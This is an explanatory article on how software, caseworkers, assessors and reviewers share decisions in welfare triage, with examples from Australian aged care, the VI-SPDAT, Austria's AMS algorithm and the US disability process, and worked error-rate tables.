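# Algorithmic Triage of Applications for Social Support: How Software, Caseworkers, Assessors and Advocates Share Decisions

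## What is algorithmic triage in social support, and who takes part in it?

Algorithmic triage is the use of software to sort people who apply for public support, such as cash benefits, public housing, help finding work, or home care. Agencies usually have more applicants than they can serve at once, and the software helps decide who comes first, how much each person gets, or which staff member, if any, looks at the file. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) lists job centers that profile job seekers and welfare agencies that use algorithms to determine eligibility, alongside uses in courts, schools and child protection. The sorting software may be a points calculator that a clerk could check by hand, or a statistical model that programmers fit to years of old records.

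### One application, from first contact to appeal

Joan Petrie, a fictional applicant, is 82, lives alone, has arthritis in both hands and fell twice last winter. She wants someone to help her shower and clean. Her application follows the order of steps in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026). Other countries merge or rename some of these steps.

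At intake, the first stage, Joan can telephone, ask her doctor to refer her, or book a meeting with a specialist officer, as the department explains in *Support at Home the new priority system and funding allocation* (2025). She reaches a caseworker, a frontline employee who handles her case for the public body. A caseworker can explain the questions, record the answers and chase missing papers, but usually cannot grant the care. Software at this stage may check her identity and screen out people who fail a basic condition such as age. Joan may also bring an intermediary, someone from outside the agency who helps people apply or appeal, such as an advocate or a welfare-rights adviser. The intermediary can collect medical letters and help Joan describe her bad days as well as her good ones, but has no power over the result.

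The next step is the sorting itself. A program can do this without human involvement by taking the recorded answers, computing a category and placing the file in a queue. In Australia, an official called the triage delegate is in charge of this step and can also find that a person is not eligible for an assessment. Staff there seek the applicant's consent to triage. Without this practice, Joan might never learn that a person or a program had sorted her application.

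Then an assessor visits. Assessors are professionals, often nurses, therapists or social workers, who examine what the applicant needs. Many work for contractors. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* reports that the department awarded $1.5 billion in five-year contracts for this work in December 2024. The assessor watches Joan get out of a chair, asks about her falls and enters answers into a form, from which the software computes a result. The assessor therefore has a good deal of influence over the information the software uses, but influence over the result varies between systems. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports the Commonwealth Ombudsman's finding that assessors in Australia cannot override the algorithm (that is, replace its result with their own).

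The legal power to decide belongs to a delegate, the official in whose name the letter goes out. The delegate ordinarily works from the file and may never meet Joan. The department's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 10 Assessment Delegate Processes* (2026) lists the delegate's options, which include agreeing with a recommendation, disagreeing with it and returning the case to the assessor. According to the guide's June 2026 edition, delegates without clinical qualifications may approve only entry-level home support, equipment and home modifications. Clinical delegates are also limited, because delegates must decide Joan's classification level, the band of support or funding she falls into, by the criteria and methods that the rules prescribe, as officials wrote in an email among the department's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The person who signs may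 therefore have the legal part of decision authority, the power to settle a case, without the practical part.

After her approval letter arrives, Joan still has to wait for a care worker. At 31 March 2026, 100,191 Australians were waiting for an ongoing home-care place at their approved level, according to GEN Aged Care Data's *Support at Home Program Data Report*. Software can keep such a queue in order and match people to places as they open. This wait may be the longest stage, and no professional is with Joan during it. If her health gets worse, someone has to notice and ask for a reassessment.

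If Joan thinks her level is too low, she can ask the department to reconsider, and after that she can go to an outside body, typically a tribunal. Depending on its statute, a tribunal can examine the decision afresh or check whether it was lawful, and it can often replace the decision or send it back. It acts only on the cases that reach it, and a win for Joan does not by itself change the program for others who received the same result and did not appeal. If a reviewer runs the same answers through the software under the same rules, the result will be the same, so Joan needs either new facts or a reviewer with the power to depart from the calculation.

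The software supplier, which does not appear in Joan's story, is a company or in-house team that turns policy into code. The code sets which questions count, how much they count, and where one level ends and the next begins. The supplier has no say in Joan's individual case and need not know that she exists, but its choices can matter more than those of anyone who meets her. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites research by Gerchick and colleagues, who studied a screening model for reports of child neglect and found that the developers' design decisions worked as policy choices outside democratic oversight.

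### Five things the software can produce

"The algorithm decided" may refer to several quite different results.

| Output | What it settles | Joan's case |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible or not | Whether the application goes any further | She qualifies for an assessment |
| Priority | How soon she gets attention or care | Her falls put her ahead of earlier applicants |
| Level of support | How much money or how many hours | One of eight ongoing levels of home care in Australia |
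| Route | Who handles the file, and how closely | A home visit, a phone call or an automatic approval |
| Flag for investigation | Whether staff treat the file as suspect | Her stated income does not match a tax record |

Some mistakes in these outputs are easier to notice than others. If the software wrongly finds Joan ineligible, she should get a refusal, which she can take to an adviser. If it gives her application the wrong priority, the delay looks to her like ordinary slowness at the agency. A wrong route may be even harder to detect, because the route can determine whether anyone reads her file at all. A flag poses a different risk, because it can lead to her losing support she already has.

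### Fixed rules and statistical models

A program with fixed rules applies instructions that people wrote in advance. A committee might agree that needing help to shower is worth two points, that a recent fall is worth three, and that a total of ten puts an applicant in the fourth level. Anyone with the rule sheet can repeat the calculation, though real rule sets can be so long that few people do.

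To build a statistical model, programmers give a computer records of past cases and their outcomes, and the computer finds the weighting of recorded facts that best predicts the outcome. The model then gives each new applicant a risk score, a number that estimates how likely that outcome is. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, 2021) describes a model that Denmark's labor-market agency built to predict which newly unemployed people are at risk of staying out of work for a long time. Someone must still choose a threshold, the score at which a person moves from one treatment to another, and that threshold is a fixed rule applied to the model's output.

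How a program computes a result does not determine what staff may do with it. An agency can treat a sophisticated prediction as one piece of advice among several, or make a simple sum binding on everyone. Officials sometimes answer criticism of a sorting tool by pointing out that it is not artificial intelligence. This may be true, and it matters for some purposes, since a points table is generally easier to explain than a model with hundreds of variables, but it does not show whether a human decides. The Australian tool, which the Australian National Audit Office describes as a "rules-based algorithm", produces binding results.

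The label is also slippery. Saxena and Guha note that researchers have no agreed definition of AI, and Flügge and colleagues count rule-based expert systems as one type of it. When they brought around 35 Danish caseworkers together to discuss where AI could support or replace their judgment, neither the researchers nor the caseworkers separated one type of system from another. For the question on the table, they apparently did not need to. (What the law counts as an automated decision is a further matter, with tests of its own.)

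### Sorting before software

Frontline staff sorted applicants long before they had computers. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) examined teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public for the state. He argued that these workers in effect make policy, because legislatures and senior officials set benefit levels and eligibility categories, but what a citizen receives depends on the routines and shortcuts of the worker they deal with.

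They can do this because they have discretion, which lets them depart from the standard result based on the facts of a case. Lipsky thought reformers could reduce discretion but would struggle to remove it. Much frontline work is too varied for instructions to cover, and some of it requires responding to the individual, because the public wants agencies to be compassionate as well as impartial. He also thought discretion persists because it supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker, which helps make the welfare state legitimate to both. Adding rules does not always reduce discretion. Welfare regulations in his day were so long, and changed so often, that staff could only enforce them selectively.

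When services are scarce, discretion leads to rationing. Lipsky wrote in *Rationing Services*, a chapter of the same book, that demand for a free service is in theory unlimited, so agencies find ways to hold it down. They ask for more documents, make people wait, explain little, or treat applicants in a way that discourages a second visit. They seldom charge money. New York City cut acceptances of new welfare cases at seven centers by 17 percent by tightening the application process. At one legal services program, about 40 percent of eligible clients with an appointment for the following week did not keep it. Some may no longer have needed a lawyer, but Lipsky thought it equally likely that others could not make the date or had decided that help would not come.

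His most useful example here is a paper algorithm. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its projects, adopted a rule meant to leave its staff no choice. Each prospective tenant would get offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios, and anyone who refused them went to the bottom of the list. The rule did not work, because staff who wanted to keep favoring their traditional clientele, elderly poor whites, told those applicants how to qualify as emergencies and stretched the exceptions. Files also went missing, which let workers find and act on the ones they preferred, and managers failed to report vacancies.

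A well-kept database would have made it harder for the Boston staff to get away with missing files and hidden vacancies. But they influenced decisions mostly through exceptions to the rule and the information used to apply it, and software also has exceptions and depends on the information it is given. Flügge and colleagues cite a study of job placement by Petersen and others, in which caseworkers kept some discretion after algorithms arrived because they decided what to record. How much discretion survives elsewhere is disputed. Some commentators hold that managers have ended frontline discretion through procedures, budgets and surveillance. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* contrasts this view with the continuing influence of Lipsky's analysis.

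### Why agencies want it, and what critics object to

Backlogs are the most obvious reason for triage. In October 2025, about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged care assessment, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals, according to the Australian National Audit Office. Someone has to choose an order for a queue that size, even if they choose first come, first served. Lipsky observed that a simple queue serves the average client at the expense of people with extraordinary needs, because it doesn't distinguish between them. A program that moves Joan forward because of her falls is at least an attempt to make that distinction.

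Agencies also want similar cases to get similar results. Two assessors may see the same applicant's kitchen and reach different views, and Lipsky's account of bias is another reason not to simply trust workers' judgment. He described how staff look for evidence that confirms their picture of clients, and how heavier police surveillance of young black people produced more arrests, which then appeared to justify the surveillance. A program gives the same output for the same answers, but it cannot guarantee that two assessors will enter the same answers.

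Tight budgets and staff shortages also encourage agencies to adopt these tools. Saxena and Guha found that American child welfare agencies were short of resources, with heavy workloads and high staff turnover, and were attracted to tools that were supposed to help them do more with the resources they had. Agencies that invested in new data systems could get grants more easily. Bad press, both over children wrongly taken from their parents and over children left in danger, added to the pressure. Child welfare differs from home care in that the families under investigation did not apply for anything. Budget and workload pressures probably apply to home care more than the fear of bad press does.

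Critics doubt that the software measures the right thing. Saxena and colleagues argue that public services define "need" and "risk" poorly and inconsistently, that records are often badly collected, and that a person's situation can change several times in a short period. If the measure is wrong, applying it uniformly repeats the error across all applicants. Critics also worry about unusual cases. A caseworker can stop and think about a situation nobody foresaw, but a program will process it like any other, and the applicant bears the result until someone changes the rules or retrains the model. This is why the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) calls for human oversight, transparency and accessible review.

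The promised savings are also uncertain. During two years of fieldwork at a child welfare agency, Saxena and Guha saw caseworkers take on extra work to repair the disruption that algorithmic tools caused. Better sorting can change who leaves the queue first, but it does not add care places, and the number of places limits how many people can leave. In the first three months of 2026, the Australian government released 79,145 ongoing home-care places, compared with 60,709 new approvals, according to GEN Aged Care Data.

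## How does software turn a person's answers into a priority or a level of support?

Before software can place an applicant in a queue, someone has to decide how to turn answers about things like showering and falls into a number. Agencies use a points form or a statistical forecast. An agency with more applicants than places may then rank everyone by the result and work down the list until the places run out.

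### Points questionnaires and the VI-SPDAT

The Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) is a short questionnaire that many North American homelessness services adopted in the 2010s. According to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024), it became the most widely used tool of its kind. It combines two older tools, a vulnerability index from the non-profit Community Solutions and a screening form from the consultancy OrgCode.

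A worker goes through the questions with the person who needs housing. The questions cover how long and how often the person has been homeless, where they sleep, drug use, risk-taking and mental health diagnoses. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) explains that each adverse answer adds one point, so the total runs from 0 to 17. The designers chose to weight every item equally, so a night on the street counts no more than a missed appointment.

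The total then falls into a band. In version 2 of the form for single adults, a score of 0 to 3 leads to no housing offer. A score of 4 to 7 leads to an assessment for rapid rehousing, which is short-term help with rent, and a score of 8 or more leads to an assessment for permanent supportive housing, which combines a lasting home with support services. One answer can therefore change whether a person is considered for a permanent home or a few months' rent. Many communities also used the score to order their waiting lists, as Homeless Hub's *New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT* (2018) describes. Australia's aged-care tool works in a similar way.

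Federal funding rules helped the form spread. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) began to reward the use of risk assessment tools in 2008 and made centralized intake a regulatory requirement in 2012. It did not prescribe a tool, according to the National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022), so local networks of providers looked for one that would satisfy the rule. The form suited them well because it was free and short and produced a single number.

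Researchers later tested whether the scores were reliable and valid. A form is reliable if the same person gets about the same score from different workers, or from the same worker a week later, and valid if the score measures what it is supposed to measure. *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* (Brown and colleagues, 2018) examined the records of 1,495 people whom services had assessed between 2014 and 2016 and found problems with both. Total scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. A 2018 analysis by the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reached the same result and also found that the form was poor at identifying the people at greatest risk of harm.

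These null results are hard to interpret because people with high scores get the strongest support. If supportive housing works, they stay housed, and their high scores look like false alarms in the data even if the score identified the right people. Petry, Hill and colleagues examined scores and returns to homelessness in 16 US communities between 2015 and 2018, and cautioned that administrative records did not allow a formal test of validity. The studies therefore do not prove that the VI-SPDAT failed to identify vulnerable people, but they do mean that communities were using it to ration homes without good evidence that it worked.

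This objection applies less to doubts about reliability, because two workers can score the same client a day apart, before any housing has changed the client's situation. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (June 2025) reports on a study of all four instruments in the SPDAT family. The study examined consistency between assessors and changes in vulnerability over time, and found limitations in the tools' reliability.

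The other complaint was about race. The *CES Racial Equity Analysis* (2019) recorded anecdotal reports that assessments led agencies to favor White people over Black and Indigenous people. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) found that White clients in Los Angeles tended to score higher than others. One plausible cause is that the score reflects only what people disclose. Someone with reason to fear the police or child protection may say no to a question about drugs, and each such answer means one point fewer. Workers who know the form can also coach clients toward answers that earn points, but not every client meets such a worker.

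OrgCode announced in 2020 that it would begin to discontinue the VI-SPDAT. Communities across the country started to reconsider their assessments the following year, and HUD set up a demonstration project to help some of them design fairer ones. HUD had never required a single tool, so replacement has been local and uneven. Allegheny County switched to its own Allegheny Housing Assessment. Los Angeles kept a revised VI-SPDAT, but the score now helps determine whether a person is eligible and no longer sets their place in line. USC's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) describes that revision, which covered the scoring, the wording of the questions and how staff asked them. The older forms have not disappeared, and in 2025 NLIHC still described the SPDATs as tools for deciding who gets rehousing help and supportive housing vouchers.

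### Statistical forecasts and the Austrian employment service

Unlike a points form, which a committee can write in an afternoon, a statistical forecast requires thousands of old records. Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began developing a forecasting model around 2016 to estimate how likely each job seeker was to find work. The model was officially named AMAS, but most people called it the AMS algorithm.

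*Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, lists ten inputs: age group, gender, group of countries for citizenship, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional labor market, and how long the person had been registered. Most were coarse. *Information That Matters* (2024) lists three age groups, a yes or no for health impairment, and only two kinds of occupation, production and services. University graduates and people who had finished secondary school were in the same education category.

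The calculation is a logistic regression, a standard way to turn several facts into a probability. Each fact has a weight, positive or negative. The program adds the weights that apply to a person, plus a constant, to get a sum *s*, and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of zero gives 50 percent, and each negative weight lowers the probability. Allhutter and colleagues (2020) reported in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* that the illustrative model in the AMS documentation gave "female" a weight of −0.14. If a man had a 66 percent chance of finding work soon, the formula would give a woman with otherwise identical entries about 63 percent. Care duties lowered the score further, but only for women. The head of the AMS justified this by saying that such duties had hardly any measurable effect on men's job prospects.

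Two thresholds then divided job seekers into three groups. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) summarizes them as people with good prospects over the next six months, people with bad prospects over the next two years, and everyone else. Holl and colleagues' 2018 technical paper on the model gives the exact thresholds. The high group's was a 66 percent chance of at least 90 days' work within seven months, and the low group's was a 25 percent chance of at least 180 days' work within two years. The AMS wanted to concentrate its support on the middle group, reasoning that people with high chances would manage alone and that expensive courses would do little for people with low ones. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) says that an employee was to confirm or correct every result.

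Critics focused on the negative weights. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, wrote that the lower scores for women and disabled people were very likely illegal under anti-discrimination law. The AMS replied that the model only reflected the "harsh reality" of the labor market. That is partly right, because a model that left gender out would not make employers treat women any better, and might overestimate how soon they would find work. But an accurate description of discrimination is a poor reason to give its victims less help. Whether the weight reduced a woman's help depended on her score. It moved women near the upper threshold into the middle group, which got the most support, but could move those near the lower threshold out of that group.

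Achterhold, Muehlboeck and colleagues, in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, found that the model tended to put women wrongly into the high group, where they would have missed out on support they needed. Most critics had the opposite error in mind. In their test, more than 30 percent of job seekers would have been misclassified, an error rate they considered too high for practical use. Most of the corrections they tried made the model fairer without making it less accurate, so at least part of the bias seems to have been avoidable.

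How much people in the low group stood to lose is less clear. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that they would have kept access to 90 to 95 percent of support measures and lost only the expensive specialized training. For some people, though, a skilled-worker course may be the one measure that would have changed their prospects. It is also doubtful that this kind of targeting saves money. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (2024) simulated an Austrian-style policy and could not confirm the efficiency gains its supporters expected.

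The model never went into regular use. Austria's data protection authority prohibited it in August 2020, with effect from 1 January 2021, the day the AMS had planned to make it mandatory. The authority argued that no law clearly permitted this kind of profiling. It also feared that advisers with little time for each client would routinely adopt the computed value. This second argument relied on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which in principle prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. A lower court, the Federal Administrative Court, lifted the ban in December 2020 because advisers made the final decision.

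Three years later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment. It had waited for the Court of Justice of the European Union to rule on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. Banks refused a loan in almost every case where SCHUFA's score was too low, and the European judges held that computing such a score is itself an automated decision if the next decision-maker draws strongly on it. The Austrian court concluded that an adviser's formal right to make the final decision did not by itself rule out an automated decision. It accepted that employment law allowed the AMS to process this data for job placement, but found nothing in that law permitting an automated decision. The lower court therefore had to find out how strongly the score would determine a job seeker's group.

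On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again found for the AMS. It held that advisers always interviewed the job seeker first and had the right, and even the duty, to depart from the computed value, which the software could not then restore. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal. The ruling was of little use to the AMS, however. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reported that the AMS had deleted all the data and development work in autumn 2020, at a loss of about 2.5 million euros, and that its head said it would not revive the project. Because the system had never run nationwide, the court could judge the AMS's training, instructions and controls but had much less evidence of how busy advisers would have behaved.

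### Ranked lists and the choice of threshold

The Austrian thresholds were fixed probabilities, so any number of people could fall into each group. Other agencies have a fixed number of places or staff hours and use scores only to rank people. The employment service of Flanders, for example, has used its risk scores to help caseworkers and line managers decide whom to contact first.

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications, of which 800 are urgent, and its tool uses a threshold to decide which to flag. The tool flags 640 of the urgent cases (80 percent) and 920 of the other 9,200 (10 percent). Staff therefore receive 1,560 flagged files, of which 41 percent are urgent. The other 160 urgent cases are among the 8,440 unflagged files, where nobody has a reason to look for them.

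Many people find the 41 percent surprising because the tool classifies 89 percent of the files correctly (8,920 of 10,000). But because urgent cases are rare, a tool that flagged nobody would be correct on 92 percent. A supplier's claim of "89 percent accuracy" would therefore be true but almost no use for judging the tool.

The proportion of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of urgent cases among all applicants. If only 200 of the 10,000 were urgent, the same tool would flag 160 of them along with 980 others, and just 14 percent of the flags would be correct. With 2,000 urgent cases, the figure would be 67 percent. A hospital discharge team and a general telephone line could therefore use identical software and see quite different proportions of correct flags.

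The agency can also move the threshold. The middle row of the table is the original example. The other two rows use invented but plausible rates for a stricter and a looser setting of the same tool.

| Setting | Urgent cases flagged | Other cases flagged | Total flagged | Correct flags | Urgent cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 480 (60%) | 368 (4%) | 848 | 57% | 320 |
| Original | 640 (80%) | 920 (10%) | 1,560 | 41% | 160 |
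| Loose | 720 (90%) | 1,840 (20%) | 2,560 | 28% | 80 |

Going from the original setting to the loose one gives staff 1,000 more files to read and finds 80 more urgent cases, about one for every 12 or 13 extra files. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed case does and what else the staff could do with the time. Most people would accept a lot of extra reading to keep an elderly woman from lying on her bathroom floor overnight, but they might not accept it to get someone into a training course a month sooner. In practice, a programmer may make this choice by picking a default value.

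Suppose staff can read only 1,000 files. If they take the 1,560 flagged files in order of arrival, they will reach about 410 urgent cases. If they start with the highest scores, they will reach roughly 510, based on the rates in the table. A random 1,000 files would contain 80. Critics of ranking sometimes overlook that even a mediocre score can be a great improvement on chance.

The drawback is that the cut-off now moves with the budget and with the other people on the list. Joan may be above the cut-off in March and below it in April because two staff members left or a hundred frailer people applied, though nothing about her has changed. A refusal letter with the words "did not meet the threshold" would be accurate but would not explain that the cut-off had moved.

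Coarse scores also produce ties. The VI-SPDAT has 18 possible totals, and *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* uses data on 63,764 people assessed over about five years. Even if their scores had been spread evenly, about 3,500 people would have shared each total. They were not all waiting at once, but a list like this still needs a second rule, such as date of arrival, to order people with equal totals. That rule may decide the outcome for anyone close to the cut-off.

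### What a score cannot contain

A need that nobody recorded has no effect on the result. The Austrian model had no input for motivation, addiction, debt or housing, although any adviser would want to know whether a client was about to lose her flat. The AMS knew about these gaps and trained advisers to look for such factors themselves. If Joan tells the assessor that she manages in the shower because she is too embarrassed to say otherwise, the program will treat her as able to wash alone, just as it would if her answer were true. More questions can close some gaps, but critics of the VI-SPDAT noticed that long and intrusive forms give people more reasons to hold back.

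The outcome that a model forecasts may also differ from need. Need is hard to observe, so designers choose a proxy, which is something recorded in a database that stands in for it. Past service use is a common choice. A person who has been to the emergency room six times looks needy in the records, while someone just as ill who lives far from a hospital, or avoids hospitals because of the bill, looks healthy. A model trained on those records will learn to send more help to people who already get some. More data won't correct this, because the additional records have the same gap.

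Homelessness research has a similar problem. The usual outcome is a return to homelessness after someone has moved into housing, in line with HUD's goals. In practice, this means a new entry in the homeless services database. Someone who dies, moves to another state or sleeps in a car without contacting a shelter has no new entry and so looks like a success. The Austrian model forecast days of employment, which does not measure how much a person would benefit from a course. Among people with poor job prospects, some would gain a great deal from help and others nothing.

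Errors also accumulate when an agency uses several instruments in sequence. If an eligibility check correctly passes 95 percent of urgent cases, a questionnaire flags 80 percent of those, and a telephone assessment confirms 90 percent of the remainder, only 68 percent get through all three steps. About 250 of the 800 urgent applicants would drop out. This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, which they may not, since someone who plays down her difficulties on the form will probably do so on the telephone as well. In that case fewer people drop out overall, but the failures repeatedly affect the same kind of person.

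Adding scores has a similar effect. If two questionnaires are each typically off by two points for unrelated reasons, their sum is typically off by about 2.8 points, or by four if both are off for the same reason. On a scale where one point separates two bands of support, either error is enough to change what a person gets. This is easy to miss because a combined score uses more information than its parts and so may look more reliable.

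### What validation would have to show

Before relying on a score, an agency should be able to show that it is stable. Two assessors who see the same applicant in the same week should put that person in the same band. The test has to include people near the boundaries between bands, where a one-point disagreement can change the band. A pilot that shows only that staff and clients find a new form workable is useful, but it does not show that the scores are stable.

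The forecast must also be accurate for people whose records were not used to build the model, preferably in the place and year in which the agency will use it. The agency should report errors at the threshold it intends to apply, in counts like those in the table. It should report them separately for men and women, for ethnic groups and for disabled people, because an overall average can hide a group that the tool regularly misses. The agency should also follow up people below the threshold. Agencies tend to check flagged cases, because staff open those files anyway, but those checks would never find the 160 missed cases in the example. If someone who does not know the scores read a random sample of unflagged files, the agency could at least estimate how many cases the tool misses.

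Even a score that passes these tests might not improve anything. Once an agency acts on a forecast, it changes the outcomes, so its later records can't show what would have happened without the help. The VI-SPDAT studies had this problem. Researchers can get around it by comparing people just above a threshold with people just below it, who should be nearly identical apart from the support they received. Where places are already scarce, a lottery among applicants with equal scores would be fairer than it sounds and would provide much better evidence.

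An error rate of 30 percent is alarming on its own, but nobody can say whether a program is worse than the advisers' own judgment unless someone measures that too. Advisers' mistakes are harder to count than a program's because advisers don't record a score. Likewise, an agency cannot defend a weak tool by claiming that people do worse unless it has measured how its own staff do on the same files.

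## How is the work divided between software and people, and who has the last word?

An agency with a scoring tool must decide which files to leave to it. Average accuracy is a poor guide, because a program that makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers overall may make far more on certain kinds of file. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have studied how to divide decisions between software and people, under names like "algorithmic triage" and "learning to defer". Their methods assume that the people who receive a file can change its outcome, which is not true in some public agencies.

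### The triage formula

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argued that automating a task involves two separate jobs. One is to predict the right answer for each case, and the other is to judge whether a person would do better on that case. Write m(x) for the machine's expected error on case x and h(x) for the human's. The difference

m(x) − h(x)

is the error an agency can expect to avoid by giving the case to a person. If staff have time for only some of the cases, they should take those with the largest difference. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that no other rule does better for a given model. The best policy is a cut-off on the difference, and the cut-off rises as staff time gets scarcer. With unlimited time it falls to zero, and people take every case on which they are more accurate than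 the machine.

Suppose an agency has 3,000 applications, a third of them simple, a third mixed and a third complex. The error rates are invented.

| Files | Machine error | Human error | Errors avoided by using people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simple | 2% | 6% | −40 |
| 1,000 mixed | 12% | 8% | 40 |
| 1,000 complex | 25% | 15% | 100 |

The software makes 390 errors if it decides every file, while people make 290. Sending people only the complex files also results in 290 errors, but takes a third of the human work. Sending them both the mixed and complex files results in 250 errors, the lowest total available. The simple files should stay with the software because people would make 40 more errors on them.

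The rule depends on the difference between the two error rates, so a high machine error rate alone is not enough reason to send a file to a person. If the program errs in 40 percent of some group of files and caseworkers err in 39 percent, the caseworkers' time is better spent on other files. An agency that sends people the files the program is least sure about can easily waste their time this way. Raghu and colleagues found that this simpler rule still beat both full automation and purely human work, but they got better results by predicting the machine's errors and the humans' errors separately.

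Their test used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors examine for diabetic damage. Doctors were wrong on roughly 5.5 percent of images and the program on 4 percent. Dividing the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5 percent. Part of the gain came from the roughly 5 percent of images on which doctors were less likely than the program to be wrong. The rest came from automation freeing time for several doctors to look at each remaining image. The table above leaves out this second gain. An agency with enough staff to read 3,000 files could spend 50 percent more time on each of the 2,000 it kept.

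The formula is much harder to apply to social support, because m(x) and h(x) both require a right answer to compare with. In the eye study, several doctors had discussed the diagnosis for each test image and agreed on a grade, which served as the right answer. Few benefit agencies have a similar way to establish the correct number of hours of home care. They would also need records of what caseworkers decide without the software, and those become scarce once everyone uses it.

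Disagreement among caseworkers also makes their error harder to calculate. If half of them would put Joan in level 3 and half in level 5, their average is level 4. Level 4 may be right, but every caseworker she could meet would get it wrong. Okati and colleagues showed that, for this reason, calculating the error from the average human answer misstates it. They also showed that a program trained to handle every file may be the wrong one to use when people take some of them, because its designers could have focused on the files it keeps.

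*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most work in this field has assumed one model and one human, and has learned the rule for dividing cases from old data. Newer methods aim to reflect the conditions of a real office. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets human accuracy change as the day's workload builds up, and sets a minimum and a maximum amount of work for people. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes a penalty for keeping cases waiting for an expert, so the penalty for handing over one more file is higher when the queue is already long. For an agency with a backlog of several weeks, this could considerably change how cases should be divided, because a slightly more accurate decision does little for someone who needed the money last month.

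### Two corrections to the error count

The 15 percent error rate on complex files applies only if people judge for themselves. If reviewers see the software's score first and shift their judgments toward it, they might err in 23 percent of those files instead. At that rate, sending only the complex files to people gives 370 errors, just 20 fewer than leaving everything to the software. Sending them the mixed files as well gives 330, more than the 290 people would make if they judged every file without the software. That total of 330 also depends on the score not affecting how reviewers judge the mixed files. If it affects them just as strongly there, moving their error rate four-fifths of the way to the software's, they err in 11.2 percent of the mixed files and the total is 362. The agency would then be paying people to read 2,000 files to avoid 28 errors, instead of the 140 it expected.

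Caseworkers may correct fewer errors if they see a program's recommendation before forming a provisional view of their own. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* simulated this with four language models acting as reviewers in a welfare office. When the models saw the recommendation first, the rate at which they corrected errors in routine cases fell by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points. The paper presents these numbers as a source of hypotheses to test on humans, and it would take experiments and field studies to learn how far real caseworkers drift toward a score. Meanwhile, an agency could take the simple precaution of having reviewers write down their own answer before they open the program's, at least for complex files.

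Counting errors also treats them as equally bad. When an agency wrongly refuses someone, that person may miss a rent payment, and then has to discover the mistake and appeal. A wrongful approval costs public money, which the agency can sometimes recover, though demanding repayment years later can also do serious harm. For cash benefits, at least, a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful approval. The difference is smaller where the number of places is fixed, as in public housing, because a wrongful approval there takes a home from someone who needed it more.

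Weighing errors by the harm they do can change who should handle a file. Suppose that 30 of the program's 120 errors on mixed files are wrongful refusals and 90 are wrongful approvals. Caseworkers are stricter, and make 60 wrongful refusals and 20 wrongful approvals. If a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful approval, the total harm is 240 for the program and 320 for the caseworkers. The agency should then leave the mixed files to the program, even though caseworkers make a third fewer errors.

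Raghu and colleagues considered a different weighting, in which a machine's error counts for more than a human's because it is harder to spot and correct, or because the public prefers human decisions. Even a very heavy weight did not rule out automation in their data, since they could identify 44 percent of the images as ones on which the program made no mistakes. It is an open question whether benefit claims include a similarly large group of cases that are safe to automate, but agencies that automate approvals are in effect assuming that they do.

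### Software approves and only people refuse

An agency that fears wrongful refusals can let a program approve the clear cases and send all the others to staff, so the program cannot turn anyone down. Applicants can still lose out if there are too few staff for the remaining files, or if a caseworker is suspicious of a file because the program didn't approve it.

The Quick Disability Determination (QDD) process of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays federal disability benefits, is similar to this arrangement but more cautious. Software picks out likely approvals, but a person makes every decision. A local SSA office first checks the nonmedical conditions, such as income, and then sends the file to a state agency for the medical decision. As the file goes out, a statistical model gives it a score between 0.0001 and 0.9999, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's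 *The Social Security Administration's Selection Process for Quick Disability Determinations* (2012). The model uses only information recorded electronically in the application. It is designed to identify cases in which approval is very likely and the medical evidence is easy to obtain. An applicant whose records are spread across four clinics could therefore score lower than someone equally ill whose records are all in one hospital.

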